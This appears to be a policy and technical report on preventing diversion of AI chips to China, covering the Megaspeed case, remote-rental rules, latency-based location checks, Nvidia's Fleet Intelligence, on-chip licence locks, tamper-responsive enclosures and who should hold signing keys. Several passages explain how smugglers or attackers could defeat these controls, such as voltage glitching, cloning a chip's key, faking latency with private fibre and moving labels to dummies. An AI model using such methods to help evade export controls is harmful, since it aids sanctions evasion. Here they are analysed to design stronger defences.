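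### The case of Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to judge a customer. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American officials inspected it with help from the Singaporean authorities. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* notes that the authorities have not disclosed any charges. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade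 blacklist. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" of the listed companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. The department can make that judgement without showing that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

Megaspeed's chips allegedly went to China. A Commerce Department official who visited its Malaysian data centre in September 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, and officials suspected, without conclusive proof, that someone might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. The New York Times reported this, according to an Arabic summary, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported a gap of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's deliveries and what Nvidia had told the US authorities, according to LB.ua's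 Ukrainian account, *Bloomberg* (2026).

The Shanghai data centre where the Blackwell rack turned up also has ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Shanghai Kezhan, one of the companies with servers there, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs papers described the goods as "storage chassis", at $264,108 each. The Straits Times points out that this price is far too high for a chassis but about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site.

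Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, said in the autumn of 2026 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. Yet in December he told the Senate that Nvidia had suspended shipments after Megaspeed would not let it open certain boxes at one site, according to Business Today. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia later saw what was in the boxes.

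Licence records would have helped with the unopened boxes. A boxed chip sends no activation request, so the issuer would have known how many chips Megaspeed had received but never switched on, and for how long. The records might have helped less with the missing 50,000 chips. If those chips were in China and Megaspeed was helping to run them, it could have requested a licence for every one, and the records would not have shown the gap that alerted reporters.

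A licence would also have let Nvidia or the government do more in June 2025 than refuse new sales. The Entity List makes spare parts harder to get but does not switch off chips that a company already has. A licence issuer could have switched them off by not renewing their licences, though it would have been acting against a company that nobody had charged with a crime.

### Renting the chips out

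A provider can also rent chips to a Chinese company without moving them, which leaves their licences valid.

Much of Megaspeed's business may have been of this kind. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes company records that include a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both were changes to an agreement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, to supply computing power from data centres abroad. The records do not show who used the computing power or whether any hardware went to China. The Commerce Department blacklisted Apex on the same day as Megaspeed. Alibaba says the listing is a mistake and that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists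 Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

A clearer example is a data centre near Osaka. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that its only user was Tencent, another Chinese technology company. Datasection, a Japanese company, owned the Blackwell chips there and had reserved most of its first 15,000 for Tencent for three years through a Tokyo intermediary. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which relays the report, says that everyone involved claimed to be following the law. Datasection confirmed only that it had a large customer.

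The arrangement was probably lawful at the time. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule changed this for large rentals to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of peak computing speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

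At that rate, each H100 counts for about 16,000 units. The Malaysian provider could rent 700 of its 1,000 chips to a Chinese company without needing permission, for a total of 11.2 million units. Renting out all 1,000 would bring the total to 16 million, which is over the threshold. Splitting the chips between two buildings might not keep the provider under it, because the rule combines the totals of linked data centres that share work. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed if the owner starts renting them to a restricted company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

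A licence lock could support this rule, but only through paperwork. Before each renewal, the issuer could require the provider to declare its large tenants and their ultimate parent companies. Under the November rule, suppliers must already ask data centres about their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that if a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is treated legally as if it knew of a forbidden use. Monthly declarations would give prosecutors signed statements to compare with bank records. The chip cannot confirm these statements because it runs the same way for every tenant. An intermediary like the one in Tokyo also makes the real tenant harder to identify.

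### Making location a condition of renewal

The issuer can get evidence of whether a chip has physically moved by timing its replies to a server. Information cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be near the server.

O'Gara and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The chip opens an encrypted connection over the internet to a landmark, a server in a known place. The landmark sends a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The issuer combines the measurements from several landmarks to estimate where the chip is.

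Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds it has to cover the distance twice, so the chip can be at most this far away:

*d* = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* km

Suppose the issuer has a landmark in Kuala Lumpur and will renew a licence only if the chip replies within 10 milliseconds. A chip replying over fibre must then be within 1,000 km. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A radio or laser link through the air is faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, but the reply would still take about 17 milliseconds. The provider's office could forward requests as before, but it could not get a signed reply back from Shenzhen in time.

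Location checks work especially well with nonce licences. Nobody can easily move a server without unplugging it, and once unplugged it needs a new licence, which requires a new location check. With stored licences, the provider could pass the check in Kuala Lumpur, load three months of permission and then ship the servers elsewhere.

Real networks make the measurement less precise. Traffic often takes indirect routes or waits in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. A chip in northern Malaysia might miss a 10-millisecond limit because its traffic goes through Singapore. The issuer could avoid such false alarms by assuming typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light, but then the provider could cheat by renting a private fibre line. If the issuer assumed 50 km per millisecond of round trip, a 25-millisecond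 reply from Shenzhen over a direct line would make the chip seem 1,250 km away, half the true distance. O'Gara and colleagues recommend taking many measurements from many landmarks, which makes it harder to fake one consistent position.

Delay measurements seem good enough to tell Malaysia from southern China, but much less useful near a border. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia's version can estimate which country a chip is in. O'Gara and colleagues list the accuracy achievable in and around restricted countries as an open research question. Satellite signals might help there. Ordinary GPS is easy to fake, but some newer satellite services authenticate their signals. The data centre would probably need an antenna, and perhaps a secure clock close to the chips.

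A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved. The issuer could refuse renewal whenever a reply is slow, which would stop a smuggler from using delays to hide a move but would also punish honest customers for network faults. An attacker could also flood the landmarks with traffic so that they cannot measure anything, and a corrupt internet provider could help disguise a route. Data centres that keep their chips off the internet could not take part in an online check.

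The most serious attack is copying a chip's private key. Someone who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could load it onto a device in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer the landmarks in the chip's place. The issuer would see a fast reply with a valid signature, so how well the chip protects its key matters more than how precisely the landmarks measure time.

Even so, location checks look like good value. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is less than the price of four of the machines that Shanghai Kezhan imported as storage chassis.

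Attestation would expose a dummy server, which has no genuine chip to sign the statement, but it does not show where a chip is or who controls it. Location verification does not show who controls a chip either, so a provider could sell its chips to a nearby front company and location checks would still give the right country.

Inspectors could find out more on site, especially if they didn't rely on labels. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels to dummies. An inspector could disconnect the building from the outside world, so that chips in another country could not answer, then send random numbers to a sample of chips and check the signed replies. She would not have to test every chip, because if 100 of the 1,000 were missing, a random sample of 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. Inspectors cannot visit every site each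 month, so an issuer might ask for attestation and location at every renewal and save inspections for customers whose records look odd.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already collects some of this evidence. Its Fleet Intelligence service, which became generally available in May 2026, uses an open-source program that the customer installs on its servers. The program reads data about the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, but cannot change how a chip works. It supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, with attestation on the last two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A customer could alter the program, so reports about older Hopper chips, including the H100, probably depend more on the customer's honesty.

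Nvidia's location feature measures communication delays to Nvidia's servers and uses its chips' confidential-computing functions, TRT World reported in 2025, when Nvidia was still demonstrating the feature privately. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that the released software would do much against smuggling, because customers could choose whether to install it.

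Nvidia has since made the service compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear whether existing partners would have to join as well. On 30 November Nvidia said it would also require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could show US officials which chips they had and where. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

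Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, O'Gara and colleagues gave 100,000 H100s as an example of what a single leading AI developer uses to train a system. Nvidia has not published a deadline for the new requirement or explained how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company has disclosed no penalties for providers that fail to comply.

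Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but cannot disable them. If the Malaysian provider moved its 1,000 chips to Shenzhen, Nvidia might see them disappear from the service or turn up in the wrong country. It could then tell the US government and refuse to sell the provider any more. An issuer could use the same reports to decide whether to renew a licence, but only for chips whose firmware checks for one. Today the provider could remove the program before shipping the servers, and the chips would still work in Shenzhen.

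## Building the lock into the silicon

A firmware lock depends on a few decisions by one small processor, such as whether a signature is valid. Anyone holding a diverted chip can attack those decisions with laboratory equipment for as long as they like. In 2025 Petrie proposed making the chip harder to attack by putting thousands of separate locks among its circuits. He and other researchers have also proposed sealing AI chips in cases that disable the chips if someone breaks in. Both ideas need new hardware, so they would take longer to introduce than a firmware update.

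### How to fool a single check

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the most common physical attack on secure boot. The attacker replaces the chip's firmware with a version that has no licence check. The chip should reject this version at startup because it has no valid signature. But the attacker can make the signature check pass by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage at the instant of the check, which is known as a voltage glitch.

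If the glitch doesn't work, the attacker can restart the chip and try again. If one attempt in 1,000 works and each takes ten seconds, he would get past the check in less than three hours on average. A manufacturer can make this harder by repeating the check and comparing the results, but the attacker still has to study only one small part of the chip.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's design scatters thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each is a small circuit that performs one essential operation, but only while it has permission. One block might route data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1, and another might add numbers.

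Each block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it does not perform its operation.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. A small processor elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a licence for each nonce, and the small processor delivers the licences to the blocks.
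4. The block checks the signature on its licence. If the signature is valid for its own nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with every operation. At zero, the block stops working until it gets another licence.

Each block checks the licence itself and doesn't rely on another block's result. The small processor that carries the messages needs little protection, because a forged licence would fail the check inside the block.

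The issuer's public key is part of the circuit's permanent pattern, so an attacker can't overwrite it, and the main design stores no secret key to extract. But the issuer can't replace the public key on finished chips, as it could if the key were stored in updatable firmware.

With this design, an attacker must defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, because each block that stays locked leaves a fault in the chip's calculations. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

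### Counting the transistors

Most of a block consists of the circuit that verifies signatures. Petrie cites a compact design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, and assumes four transistors per gate. The random number generator needs only about 70 more transistors. That makes roughly 36,000, which he rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the sum is:

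10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

His nonce calculation assumes a million chips whose blocks each receive two licences a day for five years:

10,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences × 1,825 days ≈ 3.65 × 10^13 licences

A 128-bit nonce has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. The chance that a new nonce matches one of the old licences is therefore:

3.65 × 10^13 ÷ (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 1.1 × 10^-25

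Petrie's footnote gives 1,000 blocks per chip, but his licence total fits the 10,000 blocks he uses elsewhere. With 1,000 blocks, there would be a tenth as many licences. An attacker who had collected every licence and could test ten billion nonces a second would need about 30 million years to find a match, which would unlock one block.

The calculation holds only if the nonces are random. If an attacker could force a generator to produce only a few thousand different values, he could collect a licence for each while the chip was still authorised and reuse them indefinitely. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block to make this harder.

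The 0.5% figure counts only transistors. The chip also needs wiring to carry nonces and licences to and from every block, and the blocks use power. They may also slow the operations they control, so Petrie would place them where a slight delay would not slow the chip. He acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

Testing would also be awkward because chips start out locked. The factory would need either licences to test them or a test mode that bypasses the blocks, and an attacker would look for that test mode. Manufacturing defects in the blocks would probably reduce the yield of working chips only slightly, because the blocks take up so little space. A design flaw would be much worse, because it would be in every copy of the block and could stop honest owners from using their chips.

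Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough, because protection against glitches and leaked secrets takes up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals. Part of this objection does not apply to Petrie's main design, which has no secret to leak, but the blocks would still need glitch detectors. Even if each block grew to 120,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors, so space seems unlikely to rule out the design.

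A bigger problem is the lack of testing. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, his category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He made that assessment on paper as an outsider, and nobody appears to have published a working security block for an AI chip or an independent attempt to break one. CNAS suggested in 2024 that the US government offer a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips. A test chip with a few hundred of Petrie's blocks would be a good target for a similar prize.

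### Attacking ten thousand blocks

Petrie wants the blocks to stop a secret project with a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. His more ambitious goal is to stop a government that attacks the chips openly.

Glitches are unreliable against even one circuit, he argues, and here the attacker would have to glitch thousands. But the number of blocks is not enough protection by itself. If the blocks share a power supply, one voltage pulse can disturb them all. Suppose each pulse fools 1% of the blocks that are still locked, and a fooled block keeps the allowance it has gained. After *n* pulses, the number of locked blocks is:

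10,000 × 0.99^*n*

This falls to about one block after 917 pulses, or 15 minutes at one pulse a second.

Two of Petrie's other defences address this attack. The blocks would make their checks at random moments, so a single pulse would catch few of them. Each block could also have a detector that resets the block's allowance to zero when it senses a glitch. The attacker would lose his progress with every pulse and would have to fool nearly all the blocks at once. The detectors therefore matter as much as the number of blocks, but Petrie does not count them in his 40,000 transistors.

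An attacker could instead edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that can cut and add tiny wires. The most common versions are too coarse for the smallest features of advanced AI chips, and the attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits on each chip. Petrie also proposes putting the lock's transistors beside the logic they control, so that a mistaken edit could ruin the chip. Ansari thinks a government with a specialised laboratory could edit individual chips but could not afford to edit thousands.

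Petrie is more worried about someone inserting a backdoor during the chip's design or production, because it would affect a whole production run. He proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. A small sample is enough if every chip has the backdoor and the examiners recognise it.

A software attack might need no tools. If some part of the chip can do useful work without passing through a security block, an attacker could rewrite programs to use only that part. Petrie proposes that auditors check that every path for data and computation goes through several security blocks.

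### Three other kinds of block

If all the blocks used the same circuit, one flaw might open them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing in other designs that avoid particular assumptions.

| Design | Assumption it removes | What it relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| No random numbers | The chip's random numbers are unpredictable | One-time memory that counts used licences |
| No public-key cryptography | Public-key signatures will stay secure, even against quantum computers | A secret key in each block that attackers cannot read |
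| No cryptography | Cryptographic methods and circuits are secure | A long stored secret and a delay on guesses |

A block that doesn't use random numbers makes each nonce from its own ID and a count of the licences it has used. It advances the count by applying a high voltage to an antifuse, a memory element that then stays permanently connected. Daily licences for five years need about 2,000 antifuses per block, or 20 million on a chip with 10,000 such blocks. The weak point is the high-voltage source, which several blocks would probably share. An attacker who disabled it might stop the count from advancing and reuse a licence.

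A block without public-key cryptography shares a 256-bit secret key with the issuer, which uses the key to answer the block's nonce. An attacker who extracted the key could also answer the nonce, so Petrie gives every block a different key. The issuer would then have to store 320 kilobytes of keys for a chip with 10,000 of these blocks.

Petrie says that a suitable encryption circuit takes up 20 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process. This appears to be a mistake, because only about 25 simple gates would fit in that space and encryption needs thousands. The circuit may still be small enough to use.

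A block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, which the issuer also has. Each nonce specifies 50 of them, which a valid licence has to supply. Petrie allows for 100 licences over five years, so someone who recorded them all would learn at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An average nonce would then include 25 bits that this attacker did not know. Petrie calculates that 2^25 guesses at one per second would take about a year.

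This estimate seems too optimistic because it treats every nonce as average. Some nonces would include mostly known bits, and an attacker could restart the chip until he got one. When half the secret is known, about one nonce in 6,500 has 12 or fewer unknown bits. Finding such a nonce and trying every combination would take about three hours at one step per second. If the block replaced the nonce after every wrong guess, the attack would still take only about 20 days on average. A longer secret would help but would need more antifuses. This variant looks useful as a backup, but not as the only lock on a chip.

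### The older work on locked circuits

Chip designers were working on a related problem long before governments restricted AI chips. A company that sends its design to an outside factory cannot easily tell whether the factory is making extra copies to sell on the side. Hardware metering methods let the designer count or control those copies. In 2008, Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov proposed EPIC, short for Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits. Chips would leave the factory locked, and the designer would have to supply a key to activate each one. Engineers now use the term logic locking for techniques that make a circuit compute correctly only with the right key.

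A small circuit shows how it works. Suppose the circuit has three inputs and computes:

*y* = (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*

The designer adds a gate with a key bit, *k*:

*y* = ((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*) OR *c*

An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. With *k* = 0, it passes on the value of *a* AND *b*, and the circuit works as before. With the wrong key, *k* = 1, it reverses that value, and the circuit gives the wrong output for four of the eight possible inputs. For example, if *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, the circuit outputs 0 instead of 1.

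Activation means storing the right key in the chip after manufacture. An attacker could easily guess a single bit, so a real design has many key gates in different places. Some are XNOR gates, which work the other way round, so they need a 1. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Logic Encryption* that someone who can recognise the gates can read off the key, with a 0 for every XOR and a 1 for every XNOR. Designers tried to hide this pattern by having software rearrange the circuit, but researchers broke the early schemes and have since found weaknesses in most of their successors.

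*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) concludes that no single measure, such as the length of the key, can show whether a locked circuit is secure. An attacker can often rule out most keys by studying the circuit's structure, or can remove the lock without finding the key. The steps that turn a design into a physical layout can also introduce weaknesses, so reviewers should test later versions of the design as well as the original. The key also needs protection while the chip is running, because an attacker who can read it from memory doesn't have to work it out.

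Karn and colleagues propose a more thorough method. They encode the circuit's gates as a string of bits, encrypt the string and turn the result into a different circuit. A second circuit then corrects the output. In their own tests on standard benchmark circuits, the method resisted several attacks better than earlier schemes. But they considered only attackers who lack a working copy of the chip. A smuggler could buy one chip with a valid licence and compare its outputs with those of a locked one.

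Logic locking also uses a permanent key, so it could keep a chip from working before delivery but could not stop thieves from using a chip they took after activation. A designer could combine it with Petrie's blocks by having each block supply its part of the key only while it had an allowance. An attacker who cut out a block would then have to work out its part of the key, though the record of logic locking suggests that attackers often could.

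### Which function to withhold

Some attackers of logic locking look for a key that is only nearly right. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* notes that such a key can make a locked circuit produce the same outputs as the original for most inputs. This is a particular problem for AI chips because neural networks can tolerate small arithmetic errors. A lock that corrupted the last digit of some additions might hardly affect a smuggler's customers. Making the routing of data depend on the key would be safer, since a calculation that receives the wrong data is useless.

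Another option is to withhold memory. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated ways to slow an Nvidia A100 while it runs a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. They focused on the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. One way of cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% while the model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect while it was writing its answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 80% during writing and barely affected reading.

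A lock would therefore have to restrict both the size and the speed of the cache to affect the whole job. Ma and colleagues estimate that their four chosen controls would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. This would add little circuitry to a chip, but an 80% loss would still leave a thief with a fifth of each chip's speed. Ma and colleagues designed the controls to restrain dangerous AI systems and assumed that nobody could alter the chip's hardware. A lock against smugglers could use the same controls, but it would also need protection against tampering.

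### A case that destroys the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting that protection around the whole chip. Its design, FlexHEG, seals one or more AI chips, their memory and a guarantee processor in an enclosure. All data going to or from the AI chips passes through the guarantee processor. FlexHEG's main purpose is to let AI developers prove how they are using their chips without revealing their work, but the guarantee processor could also enforce an operating licence by cutting off the chips' data when the licence expired.

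The design depends on the enclosure, because a thief who could reach the wiring might bypass the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of a break-in, which are useful only if an inspector later sees them. A lock against theft needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects the break-in and disables the chip before the thief can use it.

One way to detect a break-in is to run a fine conducting wire back and forth through the enclosure's walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature. The sensors would need a battery to keep working while the chip was unplugged, which is when a thief would most likely open the enclosure.

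Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable the chip. A capacitor could send a destructive voltage through it, which might also work on existing chips. Thousands or millions of antifuses could permanently change its circuits, but the manufacturer would have to build them in from the start. A more experimental option is a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures and could melt important parts.

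A less violent option is for the enclosure to generate a secret key by measuring tiny differences in the material of its walls. The chip would need this key to decrypt its firmware. Damaging the walls would change the measurements and make the key unrecoverable. However, a thief could get the decrypted firmware elsewhere. One dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak a copy that worked on every chip.

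Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small devices that hold cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the main American standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200. Fans need openings for air and liquid cooling needs pipes through the wall, and an attacker could get tools in through either. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with a metal-coated foam and using radio signals to detect changes in its shape.

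Sealing a whole rack also makes repairs difficult. If the rack holds 72 chips and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, at least one will fail in about half of all years. Technicians could not open the rack to replace it, so the owner would have to buy spare chips in advance and seal them inside. Smaller enclosures avoid this waste but have to fit more closely around each chip and its cooling system. A false alarm would also destroy working hardware, and Petrie and Aarne say only that such alarms should be rare.

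Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, because designers can concentrate their defences at its walls. But the enclosure is also a single point of failure, and Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat the best current ones. Designers could guard against this by using both, so that a thief would have to open the enclosure without triggering it and then defeat the blocks inside.

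### Years before the locks matter

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add security hardware to all leading AI chip designs. Chips without it would remain useful for advanced AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation launched. If manufacturers began in January 2027, locked chips would displace unlocked ones in advanced AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034.

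Ansari cites a similar estimate from the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips*, which puts development at 18 months to four years and widespread deployment at another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. These estimates are rough because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. They also exclude any time needed to persuade or require manufacturers to start the work.

Petrie and Aarne hoped to have FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. To save time, they suggest adding hardware to existing chip designs. For instance, a manufacturer could replace the network card that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre with one that contains a guarantee processor. An attacker could remove such a part more easily than one inside the chip, so the server would also need an enclosure. A lock on the network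 card alone might stop stolen servers from working together on a large training job while letting each one run smaller models.

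## Who holds the signing keys

Every lock described so far, in firmware or in silicon, accepts a licence from anyone who has the issuer's signing key. A smuggler who stole that key could write licences for every chip that carries the matching public key, and the chips would accept them. If a fire or a saboteur destroyed the key instead, nobody could renew a licence. Honest owners' chips would stop as their allowances ran out, and Petrie warns that losing every copy of the key would disable them permanently.

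Keeping extra copies of a signing key protects against losing it in a fire, but each copy is one more that could be stolen. A single copy in a vault is easier to guard but also easier to lose. People would be strongly tempted to steal the key, and the profits on smuggled chips would easily cover a generous bribe for one of the issuer's staff.

### Four possible issuers

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) argue that whoever holds the licence signing key is the real governing authority. The main candidates to hold the key are the manufacturer, a government, the cloud customer and a group of states.

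The manufacturer knows the hardware best. It has a record of each chip's public key, so it can check attestations, and it already runs servers that could issue licences. But it knows much less about who has a chip after the first resale, and it earns its money from the customers it would have to refuse. Petrie thinks manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, partly because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. A manufacturer could also misuse its power to refuse, for instance by ending renewals for old chips to sell new ones. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip companies might want to enforce their own terms of service, such as Nvidia's restrictions on using gaming GPUs to train AI in bulk. A customer whose renewal failed might not know whether it had broken an export rule or a sales policy.

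The exporting country's government has the export licences, the blacklists and its investigators' files. Unlike a manufacturer, it doesn't depend on chip sales for revenue, though it may want to protect its own technology companies. It could also refuse renewals to win an unrelated trade dispute, which is one reason foreign buyers may distrust an American issuer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a national regulator or a treaty body, which could refuse to license a chip that had moved to a prohibited place, had links to a banned user or had come under new export rules. A provider that had obeyed every rule when it bought its chips could therefore lose the use of them if the rules changed.

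The issuer could also be the government of the country where the chips are supposed to run. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that this would give that government much more power over individual users. In the Malaysian example, a local regulator could visit the data centre the same day, but it would have less reason than the US government to enforce an American rule, particularly against a large local employer.

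The cloud customer knows which of its servers are running and which are missing. It would be a sensible issuer of licences if the only aim were to make stolen servers worthless, because it wants to keep its own servers running and has every reason to refuse a thief. It is the worst choice for export control, because it could license servers that it had diverted itself. Company-1 in the Super Micro case, for example, could have signed licences for its own servers in China. The customer key described earlier gives the customer a second signature without letting it sign alone.

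A group of states could hold the signing keys jointly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allies share control over the start of large training runs by requiring cryptographic signatures from several parties, so that a diverted chip would lack approval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions a stronger version, in which the other side in a treaty signs the licences, which would let a rival state stop your chips.

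The effect of sharing depends on how many members must sign. If every member has to, each has a veto. Aarne and Petrie discuss vetoes mainly for updates to a chip's rules, but their worry also applies to licences: a state could threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless the others met its demands. Worse, a state that had secretly found a way round the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign licences for everyone else's.

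For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite arrangement, in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough. This protects well against abuse, because a chip would stop only if every state refused to sign. But it would not protect against smuggling into a member state, which could license the smuggled chips itself. If China were a member, the lock could not enforce American controls on China. Excluding China would make enforcement possible, but Chinese buyers would then have no more reason to trust the group than to trust the US government alone.

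For export controls, a regulator seems the least bad single issuer. It has the best evidence about buyers and no sales to lose, and courts or a legislature can supervise it. It could still abuse its power, but that risk is easier to limit if it doesn't control every step.

### Deciding, signing and delivering

Issuing a licence involves three jobs: deciding that a chip may run, signing the licence with the key, and delivering the licence to the chip. In Petrie's 2024 proposal, the regulator does the first two and the manufacturer delivers the licence from its existing servers. The manufacturer therefore cannot approve a licence by accident, and the regulator does not have to run a worldwide download service.

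Owners would send their device IDs to the regulator through a web portal or even by email. Chips that use nonces have to send those out as well. A chip with 1,000 security blocks produces about 16 kilobytes of nonces. Petrie notes that owners of isolated data centres may worry that an attacker could hide stolen data among the nonces.

Whoever delivers the licences cannot forge them but can withhold them. A chip's owner therefore needs a second way to get them, such as collecting the signed file directly from the regulator.

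The regulator could also separate approving chips from issuing licences. For the Malaysian provider, the regulator's export office would approve a list of 1,000 device IDs and sign the list with its own key. A separate signing office would then issue licences only for chips on that list. A bribed export official could add chips to the list, leaving a record with his signature on it, but could not issue a licence. A technician in the signing office could not add chips to the list.

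Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, also separate the signer from one source of its evidence. In their design, each GPU package contains a 5G radio, and a licensed carrier, never the chip's owner, runs the radio cell at the data centre. A regulator or its agent sends the chip a challenge, times the reply and compares the cell that the chip reports with the carrier's own records. If everything matches, the regulator or agent signs a short operating licence, called a lease. To get a lease by lying about the cell, an owner would have to corrupt the carrier as well as the chip. Rajaraman and colleagues tested the timing in simulation but not the comparison with the carrier's records.

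The issuer signs a new lease after every successful check, so the signing key has to be available day and night. An issuer that signed monthly licences could keep its key offline and bring it out on a schedule.

Chandra and colleagues would give the decision to the people an AI system affects. Supporters and objectors would commit a special currency for or against running a particular AI agent, with a formula that favours many small contributions over one large one. The result would set the computing budget in a signed licence, up to a safety limit that the participants could not raise. They intend this for systems with a clear community of users, such as a city's electricity management, and it would not help anyone identify a smuggler. However, their recommendation that a halt should be a pause with a review and due process also applies to locking chips to authorised customers.

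### Hardware security modules and delegated keys

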